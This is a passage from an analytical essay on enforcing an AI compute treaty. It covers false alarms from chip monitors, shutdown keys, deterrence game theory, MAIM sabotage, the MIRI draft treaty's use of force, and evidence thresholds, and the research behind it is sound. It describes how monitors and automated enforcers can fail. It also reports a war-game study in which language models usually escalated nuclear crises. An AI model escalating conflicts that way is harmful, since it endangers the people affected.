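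Supporters and critics disagree about how well these checks work. The Foundation for American Innovation gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles and calls this nearly perfect for identifying the country. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* calls delay-based methods complex and often unreliable for finding a precise position. Both claims can be true. Half of the errors are larger than the 60-mile median, which hardly matters in central Australia but matters a great deal in Singapore, about a kilometre across a strait from Malaysia.

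Even an exact location doesn't show who owns a chip or why it is there. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law pointed out that a chip in Singapore might belong to a large American cloud company or to a shell company that trains models for a Chinese customer. A chip might also show up in the wrong country because its owner sent it there for repair.

What happens after a failed check therefore matters more than the check's accuracy. The March text of the act requires a report to the Commerce Department when a mechanism fails "to confirm" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country. As in the Michigan fraud cases, the accused party must supply the proof. But the text first allows reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism, and the failure leads to a report that an official can investigate. If a later law used the same trigger for an automatic shutdown, a cut cable could disable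 a compliant data centre.

### The cost of a mistaken day

The direct cost of a shutdown is the number of chips multiplied by the hourly rental price and the hours lost. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, shutting down 100,000 chips would cost 100,000 × $2 × 24 = $4.8 million a day, or $9.6 million at $4 an hour.

Smaller mistakes also add up. In the earlier example, 500 data centres produced about 182 false alarms a year. If each one stopped a site with 10,000 chips for a day, the stoppages would cost about $87 million a year. An independent traffic test cut the false alarms to about two a year, which would reduce the cost to less than $1 million.

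The rental price is a low estimate of the harm, because customers usually rent chips for work that is worth more to them than the rent. A hospital that uses an AI service to read scans might have to delay diagnosis and treatment, which could be harder to compensate for than lost rent. A bank might lose the software that screens payments for fraud. Research groups could lose work as well as time, since a training run that stops suddenly has to restart from its last saved copy. Customers of one disabled site may be able to move to another, but if an AI enforcer disabled every site in a country, they would have nowhere nearby to go.

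Some mistakes would destroy the hardware. Scher and Thiergart's secure processor could sit in an enclosure that destroys the chip when it detects tampering. A technician's repair or a hard knock in transit might set it off, and no appeal could restore the chip. If such false alarms destroyed 0.1% of 100,000 chips a year, at an illustrative $30,000 each, the annual loss would be $3 million. If the enclosure switched the chip off instead, a false alarm would cost much less, provided an inspector could switch it on again.

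A government can also order a shutdown without any special hardware. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate US bill introduced in July 2026, would let the Homeland Security Department order companies to slow or shut down the most powerful AI systems. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If obeying cost the company $4.8 million a day, it would have good reason to obey even an order it believed was mistaken and dispute it afterwards. The company would know who gave the order and could contact them, whereas an operator whose licence had failed to renew might not know whom to contact.

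### Slowing, stopping and waiting

To limit these costs, a treaty body could slow the chips instead of stopping them, or allow a grace period before any restriction began. Suppose an alarm goes off at a site with 100,000 chips and reviewers need three days to decide whether it is correct. The table uses the $2 price and assumes the chips would otherwise be in full use. The last row also assumes that 30% of the site's work is large-scale training.

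| Response during the three days | Cost if the alarm is false | Full-speed computing a cheater gets if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Stop every chip | $14.4 million | None |
| Run at 20% of normal speed | $11.5 million | 0.6 days |
| Run at half speed | $7.2 million | 1.5 days |
| Grace period, with no restriction | None | 3 days |
| Block the fast links that large-scale training needs | $4.3 million | None for large-scale training, if the block works |

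In the first four rows, a false alarm denies a compliant operator as much computing as a true alarm denies a cheater. The ratio of these losses therefore depends on the share of alarms that are true. In the example where 8% of alarms were true, stopping sites would take about 11 hours of computing from compliant operators for every hour it took from cheaters. After the independent traffic test, when 89% were true, it would take one hour from compliant operators for every eight from cheaters.

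Blocking the links is better because it targets the forbidden activity and lets the rest of the site keep working. But Scher and Thiergart warned that advances in distributed training, which spreads one run over many separate groups of chips, could make small groups useful to a cheater. The block would also hurt operators whose permitted work needs the fast links, such as weather services.

The gentler responses all give a cheater more time to train. A three-day delay is only about 3% of a 90-day training run, but a cheater already in the last three days could finish the run. If the resulting model could help someone build a weapon, many governments would accept losing 11 hours of compliant use to prevent one hour of cheating. A cheater could also use each new grace period to train a little more.

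A treaty body can partly answer this objection by giving each site a fixed number of grace days, say six a year, so that repeated alarms do not give it unlimited time. It can also shorten the grace period when earlier records suggest that a run might be nearly complete. Neither measure helps if the first alarm comes on the last day of a secret run. The argument for stopping chips at once is strongest then, although how much evidence should justify such a precautionary pause is a separate question.

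Exempting essential services would reduce the harm further, but it would tempt a cheater to label a training run as hospital work. Keeping the exemption small can limit that risk. A group of 128 exempt chips would provide about 92,000 chip-hours in 30 days, or 1.3% of the capacity of a 10,000-chip site. That may be enough to keep a hospital's scanning service running but is far too little for a large training run. The operator would have to set the exempt chips aside in advance, because it may not know which of its thousands of customers are hospitals.

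### Who holds the keys

Baker and colleagues say that verification tools that can also enforce a rule need particular caution, and they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Chips can be designed to require this approval cryptographically. For example, five parties could each hold a signing key, and the chip would obey a shutdown command only if it carried three valid signatures. A hacker would then have to steal three keys, and no government could disable a rival's chips on its own.

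Suppose that each of five parties has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a mistaken shutdown. If they judge independently, the chance that at least three approve is 0.86%. If the accuser always approves and an ally of the accused always refuses, a shutdown needs approval from two of the other three, and the chance of a mistaken one rises to 2.8%. If all five rely on the same AI-written summary, which has a 10% chance of misleading them all, the chance is 10% regardless of how many signatures the chip requires.

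Requiring more signatures also makes it harder to stop a real breach. Suppose each neutral party approves a justified shutdown 90% of the time. If the five signers include the accuser and one ally of the accused, a justified shutdown is approved 97% of the time. With two allies, both neutral parties must approve, which happens 81% of the time. With three allies, the shutdown is never approved, and the accused is as safe as a state whose ally has a veto in the Security Council.

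Expiring licences reverse the default, as snapback did for the sanctions on Iran. The chips stop unless enough parties renew the licence, so a party that is slow, on holiday or cut off from the network has the same effect as one that votes to stop them. If all five parties had to sign each renewal, any one of them could disable the chips by doing nothing. If any two signatures were enough, four parties would have to withhold theirs. Designers who want shutdowns to need broad agreement should therefore require many signatures for a stop command and few for a renewal.

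## Retaliation, escalation and the loss of reasons to comply

A treaty body threatens to impose sanctions or disable chips so that governments lose more by cheating than they gain. False alarms can bring the same penalties on governments that kept to the treaty, and a government that expects to be penalized whatever it does has less reason to comply.

### When compliance stops paying

Suppose a state weighs its choices once a year and every alarm leads to a penalty. The treaty is worth *V* to the state, cheating would bring it an extra gain *g*, and the penalty would cost it *S*. The detection probability *d* and the false-alarm probability *f* here apply to the whole state for a whole year. If it complies, it can expect *V* − *f* × *S*. If it cheats, it can expect *V* + *g* − *d* × *S*. It therefore has reason to comply only if

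(*d* − *f*) × *S* ≥ *g*

Suppose also that a state outside the treaty gets nothing, because its rivals would then build whatever the treaty forbids. A compliant state has reason to stay only if

*f* × *S* < *V*

The table uses a detection probability of 0.9 except in the last row, where a second, independent test has to confirm each alarm. That test catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 10% of compliant states.

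| Case | Penalty | False-alarm probability | Largest gain from cheating that the threat outweighs | Yearly cost of false alarms to a compliant state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few false alarms | 100 | 0.01 | 89 | 1 |
| Many false alarms | 100 | 0.3 | 60 | 30 |
| Many false alarms, heavier penalty | 148 | 0.3 | 89 | 44 |
| Many false alarms, second test | 100 | 0.03 | 78 | 3 |

Suppose a treaty is worth 25 to a state, and cheating would gain it another 70. When false alarms are rare, the state expects 24 if it complies, 5 if it cheats and 0 if it leaves, so it complies. When they are common, it expects −5 if it complies, while the other two figures stay the same, so its best choice is to stay in the treaty and cheat.

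A heavier penalty restores the threat but also makes staying in the treaty more burdensome. The second test does better. It misses more breaches, which lowers *d* to 0.81, but it widens the gap between *d* and *f* and cuts the burden on compliant states by nine-tenths.

A false-alarm probability that is small for one test can be large for a state. In the earlier data-centre example, a compliant state with fifty sites expected about 18 false alarms a year. If each one led to a penalty, the state would almost certainly be penalised at least once, so *f* would be close to 1 and the threat of a penalty would not deter violations. With the independent traffic test, *f* would be about 17%.

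Nobody knows what an AI treaty would be worth to each state. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models a related problem, a proposed moratorium on superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every mental task), and calculates how high various costs must be before restraint is in a state's own interest.

### Punishment when nobody cheated

Parties to a treaty often have no outside body to impose penalties, so they punish a breach by suspending their own compliance. In 1984 the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter modelled this kind of punishment in a setting where the parties cannot see who cheated. Their example was a cartel, a group of firms that agree to produce less to keep the price high. Each firm sees only the market price, not how much the others produce, and the price falls if somebody cheats but also if customers buy less. The firms cooperate until the price drops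 below an agreed level, compete for a fixed number of rounds, and then cooperate again.

If the firms choose the price level and the length of the punishment well, none of them can gain by cheating. Price wars still break out, because demand sometimes falls on its own. When one starts, every firm can work out that nobody cheated, but they all still have to carry out the punishment, because if they forgave every fall in price, each could cheat and blame weak demand.

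Frequent false alarms could keep an AI treaty out of force most of the time if its parties suspended it for ten months after every alarm. With a 1% chance of a false alarm each month, the treaty would run for an average of 100 months before a suspension and be out of force about 9% of the time. With a 30% chance, it would run for a little more than three months on average and be out of force 75% of the time. The threat of suspension would also weaken, because the parties would have few treaty benefits left to lose.

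The firms in Green and Porter's model could observe only the price, but treaty parties can inspect a site before they suspend anything, which lowers the probability of a false alarm.

### Forgiveness under error

The cartel's punishments end on schedule, but game theorists have also studied retaliation without a fixed end, using the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, two players choose to cooperate or defect. In the usual version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The best-known strategy, tit for tat, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

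Two tit-for-tat players, who each copy the other's last move, cooperate until one of them misreads a move. If A mistakes B's cooperation for defection, A defects in reply, B defects in turn, and they alternate punishing each other until another misreading either restores cooperation or makes both defect at once. Over the long run, each cooperates only half the time. Making errors rarer does not raise this average, because it also makes accidental reconciliation rarer.

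The players can escape repeated retaliation by letting some apparent defections pass. In 1985, the Swedish researcher Per Molander worked out what share to forgive. In this game, a single defection gains 2 points (5 instead of 3), and retaliation in the next round takes away 3 (0 instead of 3). If the other player forgives a third of the time, the expected loss falls to 2, which cancels the gain. With more forgiveness, a player would gain by defecting. If both players forgive a third of apparent defections and misread one move in a hundred, each cooperates about 98% of the time.

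A player can safely forgive less as the temptation to defect grows. If defecting gained 2.9 points, a player could forgive only about 3% of apparent defections. The method also depends on having a next round, so it offers little protection against a breach that would permanently decide the contest.

Another remedy is contrition, in which a player who defected by mistake accepts one round of punishment without retaliating. This works when the player knows about the mistake. After a false alarm, however, the accused state knows that it complied and sees the penalty as an unprovoked attack, so the accuser has to be the one who holds back.

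Repeated interaction can make a rivalry less stable, as it does in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, which models the race between the United States and China to build AI that matches people across all mental tasks (AGI). In the model, cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but the two sides' incentives lead them to sabotage each other. The possibility of a pre-emptive strike also made the rivalry less stable.

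### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

In practice, no government knows the false-alarm probability it faces. It can only judge from how accusers have treated other states, and Iraq is the case many remember. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm and sent weapons inspectors back after a four-year absence. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. Documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger were not authentic. American officials had said Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, but the inspectors thought they were probably for rockets.

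Hans Blix, who led the inspectors looking for chemical and biological weapons, had found no active programme and wanted a few more months of inspections. The United States and Britain invaded on 20 March 2003. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

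Much of the case against Iraq rested on gaps in its records. Iraq could not document the destruction of all its old anthrax and nerve agent, and its accusers treated whatever was undocumented as a hidden stockpile. The accounting problem was the same as at Tokai, but this time an invasion followed. In February 2003, before the invasion, Blix had told the Security Council not to assume that unaccounted-for weapons existed, though he did not rule it out.

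The 2003 invasion of Iraq was mistaken enforcement to the extent that it punished Iraq for weapons it no longer had. Iraq was not entirely innocent, since it had deceived inspectors in the 1990s, and in March 2003 it was still destroying missiles that exceeded the permitted range. The mistake did not come from an automated monitor. Inspectors had checked the accusation and found little to support it, but nothing obliged the accusers to accept their findings.

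North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003. In April it said that disarming through inspections had brought on a war instead of averting one, though it had its own reasons for saying so. Libya, by contrast, agreed that December to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, although it had begun talks with Washington and London before the invasion of Iraq. The war may have frightened some governments into compliance and convinced others that compliance was useless.

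### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Iraq could not strike back at the countries that invaded it, but nuclear powers can retaliate when attacked. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that these countries threaten each other's AI projects, an arrangement it calls mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could still destroy the other after suffering a first strike.

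Under MAIM, each power watches its rivals' AI projects and sabotages any that it believes pose an unacceptable risk, without needing a treaty body to find a breach first. It would start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. Knowing this, governments would avoid the most provocative projects. To keep the system stable, the proposal recommends talks about which projects would provoke an attack, building data centres far from cities, and AI-assisted inspections to help distinguish dangerous projects from sites that only run consumer services.

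Nuclear retaliation follows an attack, but sabotage under MAIM comes before one and depends on a forecast of what a rival's project will become. Making that forecast is harder than deciding whether missiles are in the air, as missile-warning officers had to do. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is really preparing a nationwide cloud-computing service. The United States sabotages the project, and China retaliates.

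The chips in Arnold's example are real, so no sensor has to fail. He argued that counts of chips and data centres are poor guides to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many American officials with a strong model that cost considerably less to develop than its American competitors' models. Spying on a rival also looks much like stealing its technology, so closer monitoring can raise tension. Fear of a misjudgement could then reinforce itself, because if each government expects to be attacked once it seems close to superintelligence, each has a reason to attack first.

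Other critics doubt that the threat would work. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Michael Mazarr wrote that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious threshold for launching an attack. In *Refining MAIM*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work on superintelligence, also found the proposed thresholds unclear and impossible to monitor. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes mutual threats of sabotage as a possible default outcome, but one that would be stable only if each side could see and sabotage the other's projects well enough.

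The mildest responses to a suspected violation may be the first to disappear. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that better surveillance and security could make covert sabotage infeasible. Governments could then threaten only missile strikes, so any response to a misread signal would be a serious mistake.

### Force in the MIRI draft

MAIM can operate without a treaty, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that provides for the use of force. This MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, under an Executive Council whose only initial members would be the United States and China.

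Article XII allows any party to take "protective actions" when there is credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the rules, or imminently intends to. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. They should be a last resort, after measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council, except in emergencies and time-sensitive situations. The attacker must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The Council reviews the action afterwards.

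The attacker therefore judges the evidence first, but an inspection of a suspected site needs the consensus of the Council. The draft would make it easier to attack a site than to inspect it. If the United States suspected a Chinese data centre, for example, China could block an inspection but would have no vote on a strike.

A second version of the draft, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is better in this respect because its 15-member Council approves inspections by majority vote, so no single power can block one. The review after a strike would also be more independent than under a two-member Council, which would leave the United States and China to judge each other's attacks and their own.

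But the second version also presumes that any unauthorised AI development above the training limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, which could turn small errors into large ones. The presumption would cover a permitted run that went 1% over the cap. Any strike would still have to be necessary and proportionate, which ought to rule out bombing a data centre for a 1% overrun, but again the attacker would be the first to decide whether a strike met those conditions.

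Both versions forbid reprisals against measured protective actions that meet the article's requirements. Those requirements refer to credible evidence, which can still be false. A compliant state could therefore lose a data centre to an honest mistake after promising not to retaliate, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power keeping that promise.

Leaving the treaty would not remove the danger of mistaken enforcement. A party must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large groups of chips or make them permanently unusable. It can still face protective actions after it has left. Because the expected harm from false alarms continues after withdrawal, fewer states would leave to avoid it. A state that feared a mistaken strike could still scatter or hide its chips, which would look like evidence of cheating.

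Scher and colleagues defend stating the threat openly. They call such deterrence "core" to the agreement and argue that explicit rules make incentives clearer and allow safeguards against misuse. States can attack each other without a treaty, so written conditions might restrain them. One precedent they cite is the 1998 bombing of Iraq. Iraq had obstructed inspectors, but according to the Iraq Survey Group, its chemical weapons had been gone for seven years.

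### The danger of slow enforcement

Advocates of deterrence answer that weak enforcement also leads to war. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will break treaties not backed by the threat of force. Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept that poor visibility could drive states towards miscalculated escalation, but they blame the race for superintelligence, which they say would create the same fears without MAIM. They add that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals. They also doubt that wary rivals would agree to halt development unless they could detect and stop violations.

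The compliance inequality supports part of this argument. Suppose a careful review cuts the false-alarm probability from 30% to 1% but takes so long that some cheaters finish before the penalty arrives. A penalty of 100 would still deter gains of up to 60, as it did before the review, only if the treaty body caught at least 61% of breaches in time. If it caught 40%, the penalty would deter gains only up to 39. Compliant states would face fewer mistaken penalties, but they would have more reason to fear that a rival was cheating successfully.

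*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why that fear could be worse than in the Cold War. In its model of a nuclear stand-off, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

(*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) ÷ *π*

where *I* is the cost of acting, *D* is the damage if the strike fails, and *π* is its chance of success. If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, the prize must exceed 102 when the strike has an even chance, and 910 when the chance is 10%. A state that can retaliate therefore makes waiting safe for both sides. The paper assumes that the winner of an AI race would dominate the loser completely, leaving it no means of retaliation, so waiting offers no such safety. If a less decisive lead is more likely, governments can afford to be more patient.

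Simulated crises give some evidence against relying on either threats or restraint. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of war games in which language models played nuclear powers, found that opponents backed down after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions and usually escalated in return. They also escalated against a model that they trusted not to respond aggressively. Governments may behave quite differently from language models.

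Force can also make an accusation harder to check, as it did in Iran after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. If an attack on a data centre had the same effect, both sides would have to guess what remained.

The time available to check an alarm depends on how fast AI would advance. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could enter a site within 24 hours of the Council's call, and an accused government would have five days to explain itself, so both steps would easily fit into that period. Arnold worries about a leap that takes days or hours, in which case even the fastest inspection could come too late.

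## How much evidence each penalty should need

If no inspection can settle a suspicion in time, a treaty body has to act on a probability or let the suspected breach continue. The probability it should require before acting depends on the harm of acting against a compliant state and the harm of letting a real breach continue.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Let *p* be the probability that the accused state committed the breach, given all the evidence. *A* is the harm of punishing an innocent party, and *B* is the harm of letting a real breach pass. If the treaty body imposes the penalty, it can expect to do harm of (1 − *p*) × *A*. If it does nothing, the expected harm is *p* × *B*. The penalty is the better choice when *p* × *B* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *A*, which means

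*p* > *A* ÷ (*A* + *B*)

When wrongly imposing a penalty and wrongly withholding it are equally harmful, the threshold for imposing it is a 50% probability of a violation. The American legal scholar John Kaplan applied this reasoning to criminal trials in 1968. The English jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer makes a wrongful conviction ten times as harmful as a wrongful acquittal, so the threshold is 10 ÷ (10 + 1), or about 91%.

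*B* should include only the harm that the penalty would prevent. Sanctions imposed after a secret training run has finished cannot stop that run, though they may deter the next one, so they need stronger evidence than the seriousness of the breach suggests.

Suppose a monitor flags a data centre with 100,000 chips, and a secret run there would do $1 billion of harm. The figures below are invented, except for the chip costs, which use the illustrative prices from the earlier shutdown examples.

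| Response | Harm if the state is innocent (*A*) | Harm prevented if it is guilty (*B*) | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for data | $0.1 million | $10 million | 1% |
| One-week pause of all chips | $33.6 million | $100 million | 25% |
| Military strike | $23 billion | $1 billion | 96% |

The request takes up some of an innocent operator's staff time and prevents little harm, because a guilty operator would usually lie. The pause costs a week's rent on the chips and delays a guilty operator. The strike destroys $3 billion worth of chips and carries a 2% risk of a war costing $1 trillion, which adds $20 billion to its expected cost. These sums leave out the people a strike would kill, so the evidence threshold for a strike would be higher than they imply.

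In the earlier example of 500 data centres, 8% of the electricity alarms were true, which is enough to justify a request but not a pause. After the independent traffic test, 89% were true, which is enough for a pause but not a strike. To justify the strike, the treaty body would need a third independent piece of evidence that is about three times as likely to appear at a guilty site as at an innocent one.

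### Why irreversible penalties need more

The formula compares acting now with never acting, but a treaty body can often wait and find out more. Suppose the probability of a breach has reached 97%, just above the threshold for a strike, and an inspection next week would show whether the state is guilty. If it is, the delay does $100 million of harm. Waiting has an expected cost of 97% of $100 million, or $97 million. Striking now has an expected cost of 3% of $23 billion, or $690 million, so the body should wait.

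The same formula, with the loss from delay in place of *B*, gives the threshold for acting without waiting. In this case, the threshold is 23 ÷ 23.1, or 99.6%. A pause needs less caution because the treaty body can end it the day the inspectors clear the site.

### When a breach could be catastrophic

A large enough *B* lowers the threshold almost to zero. If the secret run would do $10 trillion of harm, the threshold for a strike falls from 96% to 0.2%, and an electricity alarm with an 8% chance of being true would justify bombing the site. People who think superintelligence could kill everyone would put *B* higher still. This is the best argument for acting on weak evidence. If the harm really would be that large, insisting on near-certainty would be reckless.

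But the premise has to be true of the run in question. If only one forbidden run in 1,000 would end in catastrophe, *B* is $10 billion and the threshold for a strike goes back up to 70%. If the strike also carries a 1% risk of a nuclear war that would cost $10 trillion, *A* rises to $103 billion and the threshold to 91%.

A catastrophic *B* lowers the evidence threshold for milder responses as well as for strikes. A pause that can stop the run prevents most of the harm without killing anyone, so even weak evidence of a catastrophic breach is a good reason to stop the chips within the hour. Such evidence supports a strike only where nothing milder would work.

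Governments making these estimates will be biased. The accuser bears little of *A* and may exaggerate *B*. In the $1 billion example, an accuser that counted only a tenth of the harm to an innocent state would strike at 70% confidence instead of 96%. Parties to a treaty would do better to agree on the thresholds before any accusation, when none of them knows which side it will be on.

### What the International Court of Justice demands

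The International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, demands more certainty for graver charges, though it does not express its standards of proof as percentages. In 1946 two British warships struck mines off Albania, and 44 men died. Britain alleged that Yugoslavia had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. In its 1949 Corfu Channel judgment, the court held that such a grave charge needed "a degree of certainty that has not been reached here".

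The court still found Albania responsible on a lesser charge. Experts the court sent to the coast reported that Albanian lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines there, so the court concluded that Albania must have known about them and should have warned shipping. The court took a similar approach in Bosnia's case against Serbia in 2007. It required "fully conclusive" evidence that Serbia had committed genocide and ruled that the evidence fell short, but it held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica.

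This practice fits half of the formula. A finding of genocide does more harm to an innocent state than a finding of negligence, so *A* is larger. But ignoring a real breach also does more harm when the breach is more serious, and the court's standard doesn't reflect that. A court that rules years after the event can leave out this harm because it can no longer prevent the breach.

The court can order provisional measures in urgent cases. A state requesting them must show that the rights it claims are plausible and that irreparable harm is imminent, but it does not yet have to prove a breach. In January 2020 the court ordered Myanmar to protect its Rohingya minority from genocide, without deciding whether Myanmar had committed any. A precautionary pause, meaning a temporary shutdown before any finding of guilt, would rest on the same distinction between preventing imminent harm and proving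 a breach.

A state that alleges a fact normally has to prove it. When Argentina complained in 2006 about a pulp mill on the Uruguayan side of a shared river, it argued that the precautionary approach obliged Uruguay to show that the mill was safe. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in 2010. In another case later that year, it said that the burden of proof does not always fall on the state alleging a fact, because a public authority can usually produce records showing that it followed proper procedures. Under an AI treaty, the accused operator would hold the logs, so the treaty might require the operator to produce them while leaving the accuser to prove the breach.

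A state that responds to an attack with military force may also have to prove who was responsible. In April 1988 an American frigate struck a mine in the Persian Gulf, and four days later the US Navy attacked Iranian oil platforms. Mines found in the same area had serial numbers matching those of known Iranian mines. In 2003 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to prove Iran's responsibility, and it called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

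### When a state refuses access

In the Corfu Channel case, Britain refused to hand over its naval orders, citing secrecy, and the court drew no conclusion from the refusal. The IAEA has been stricter. In 1993 its Board found North Korea in non-compliance after the country refused to let inspectors visit two sites suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. The agency already had other grounds for suspicion, because its own samples had contradicted North Korea's declaration.

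Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could treat a state's refusal to cooperate either as presumptive evidence of the underlying breach or as a procedural violation. The presumption is sound only if innocent states rarely refuse. Suppose 90% of guilty operators refuse an inspection, as do 30% of innocent ones, who want to protect trade secrets. A refusal then raises the probability of a breach from 8% to about 21%, which is still too low for the one-week pause. If only 5% of innocent operators refuse, it rises to about 62%.

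A treaty can make refusals more informative by offering inspections that protect secrets, because innocent operators would then have less reason to refuse. Treating refusal as a separate violation is safer than presuming guilt, because the state has actually committed the breach it is penalised for. But the penalty has to be large enough that a state with something to hide would not simply accept it.

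### Presuming that the computer is right

An accused party gains little from a high standard of proof if the judges assume that the evidence against it is correct. Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the Ministry of Justice's call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Until 1999, anyone who relied on computer evidence had to show that the machine was operating properly and that any faults had not affected its output, according to *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Parallel Parliament's record of proceedings in the House of Lords. Parliament repealed that rule on the advice of the Law Commission, the body that reviews the law.

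In 1999 the Post Office began to install Horizon, an accounting system built by the Japanese company Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, who run local branches, had to make up any shortfall that Horizon showed. Many could not, and the Post Office prosecuted them for theft, fraud or false accounting. About 1,000 people were wrongfully prosecuted, according to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*. Some went to prison, and some took their own lives. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create shortfalls and had done so.

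The presumption was one of several causes of these convictions. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it blamed the Post Office for failing to investigate Horizon's reliability and to disclose what it knew. But the presumption let prosecutors avoid proving that Horizon worked, and having to prove it would have forced them to look for its faults.

In principle the accused can easily rebut the presumption. *The presumption that computers are reliable*, an article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, describes a low threshold for rebuttal, after which the party relying on the evidence must prove that the computer was reliable. But a subpostmaster still needed some sign of a fault, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence of faults. Many subpostmasters later testified that the Horizon helpline had told them nobody else was having the same problem. In March 2026,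 according to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron, a member of the Lords, asked ministers how people could contest a computer's error without proper access to the system.

Presuming that a treaty monitor works correctly would mean setting its false-alarm probability at zero. Every alarm would count as true, however rare cheating was, and a single reading would be enough evidence even for a military strike. The accused state would have to find the fault in a system that its rivals might be running.

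The presumption remains in force. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed replacing it with a rule that courts could admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. According to Parallel Parliament's record, she withdrew the amendment after the government offered to deal with the problem through court rules instead. In the same debate Lord Arbuthnot, who had long campaigned for the subpostmasters, cited a letter from the minister saying that French prosecutors must show that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that German courts rely on a system's output only if the system has passed formal tests. He said that these rules had not brought either country's criminal courts to a halt.

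The judges and lawyers who write the court rules were more cautious. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's minutes, *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026), record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked. The committee approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers. According to its agenda, these would encourage compliance with existing conditions for admitting evidence, so they would not abolish the presumption. The committee's *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October, did not change the part on hearsay, where the draft belongs.

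The committee's worry has some merit in ordinary courts, where almost every case involves a phone record or a bank statement. It would matter much less under a treaty, which might produce a few contested accusations a year. It would be reasonable to require the monitor's operator to prove in each case that the monitor was working, and to disclose its known faults and any similar complaints from other sites.

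### A ladder for ambiguous findings

For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues' working paper sets out escalating responses: clarification, focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a precautionary pause and partial penalties. The cost formula helps to decide which of these an AI enforcer could take by itself.

A request for clarification needs so little evidence that a machine could send it automatically. The operator might reply that the load was a weather simulation and attach the job records. Suppose such replies clear 80% of the false alarms in the 500-site example and wrongly clear a tenth of the true ones. About 36 false alarms and 15 true ones would remain each year, so the share that are true would rise from 8% to 29%.

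In a focused investigation, the machine could collect more readings from sensors already on the site, or re-run a random sample of the declared work on trusted computers. If this clears 90% of the remaining false alarms and misses 5% of the breaches, about 79% of the alarms that remain are true, which is above the 25% needed for a week's pause. The treaty could let software order these checks within a fixed monthly limit, so that a faulty meter could not trigger them at a site indefinitely. The gain would be smaller if the checks relied on the same records as the operator's reply.

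More intrusive checks, such as reading an operator's code or interviewing its staff, need a human decision. Inspectors cannot unlearn a trade secret, and a rival might plant a false alarm to trigger an inspection. The people deciding should therefore consider who would benefit from the inspection as well as how strong the evidence is.

Shortening a precautionary pause does not necessarily justify imposing it automatically. Halving its length halves both the cost to an innocent operator and the delay to a guilty one, so the probability of guilt needed to justify the pause stays about the same. The exception is a breach in which the next few hours are decisive, such as the theft of a trained model. Blocking the transfer for six hours might cost an innocent operator $50,000 but prevent at least $10 million of harm if the theft were real, which puts the threshold at 0.5%. A machine could impose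 that block alone, provided that the block expired after six hours unless people renewed it and the machine could not keep starting new ones.

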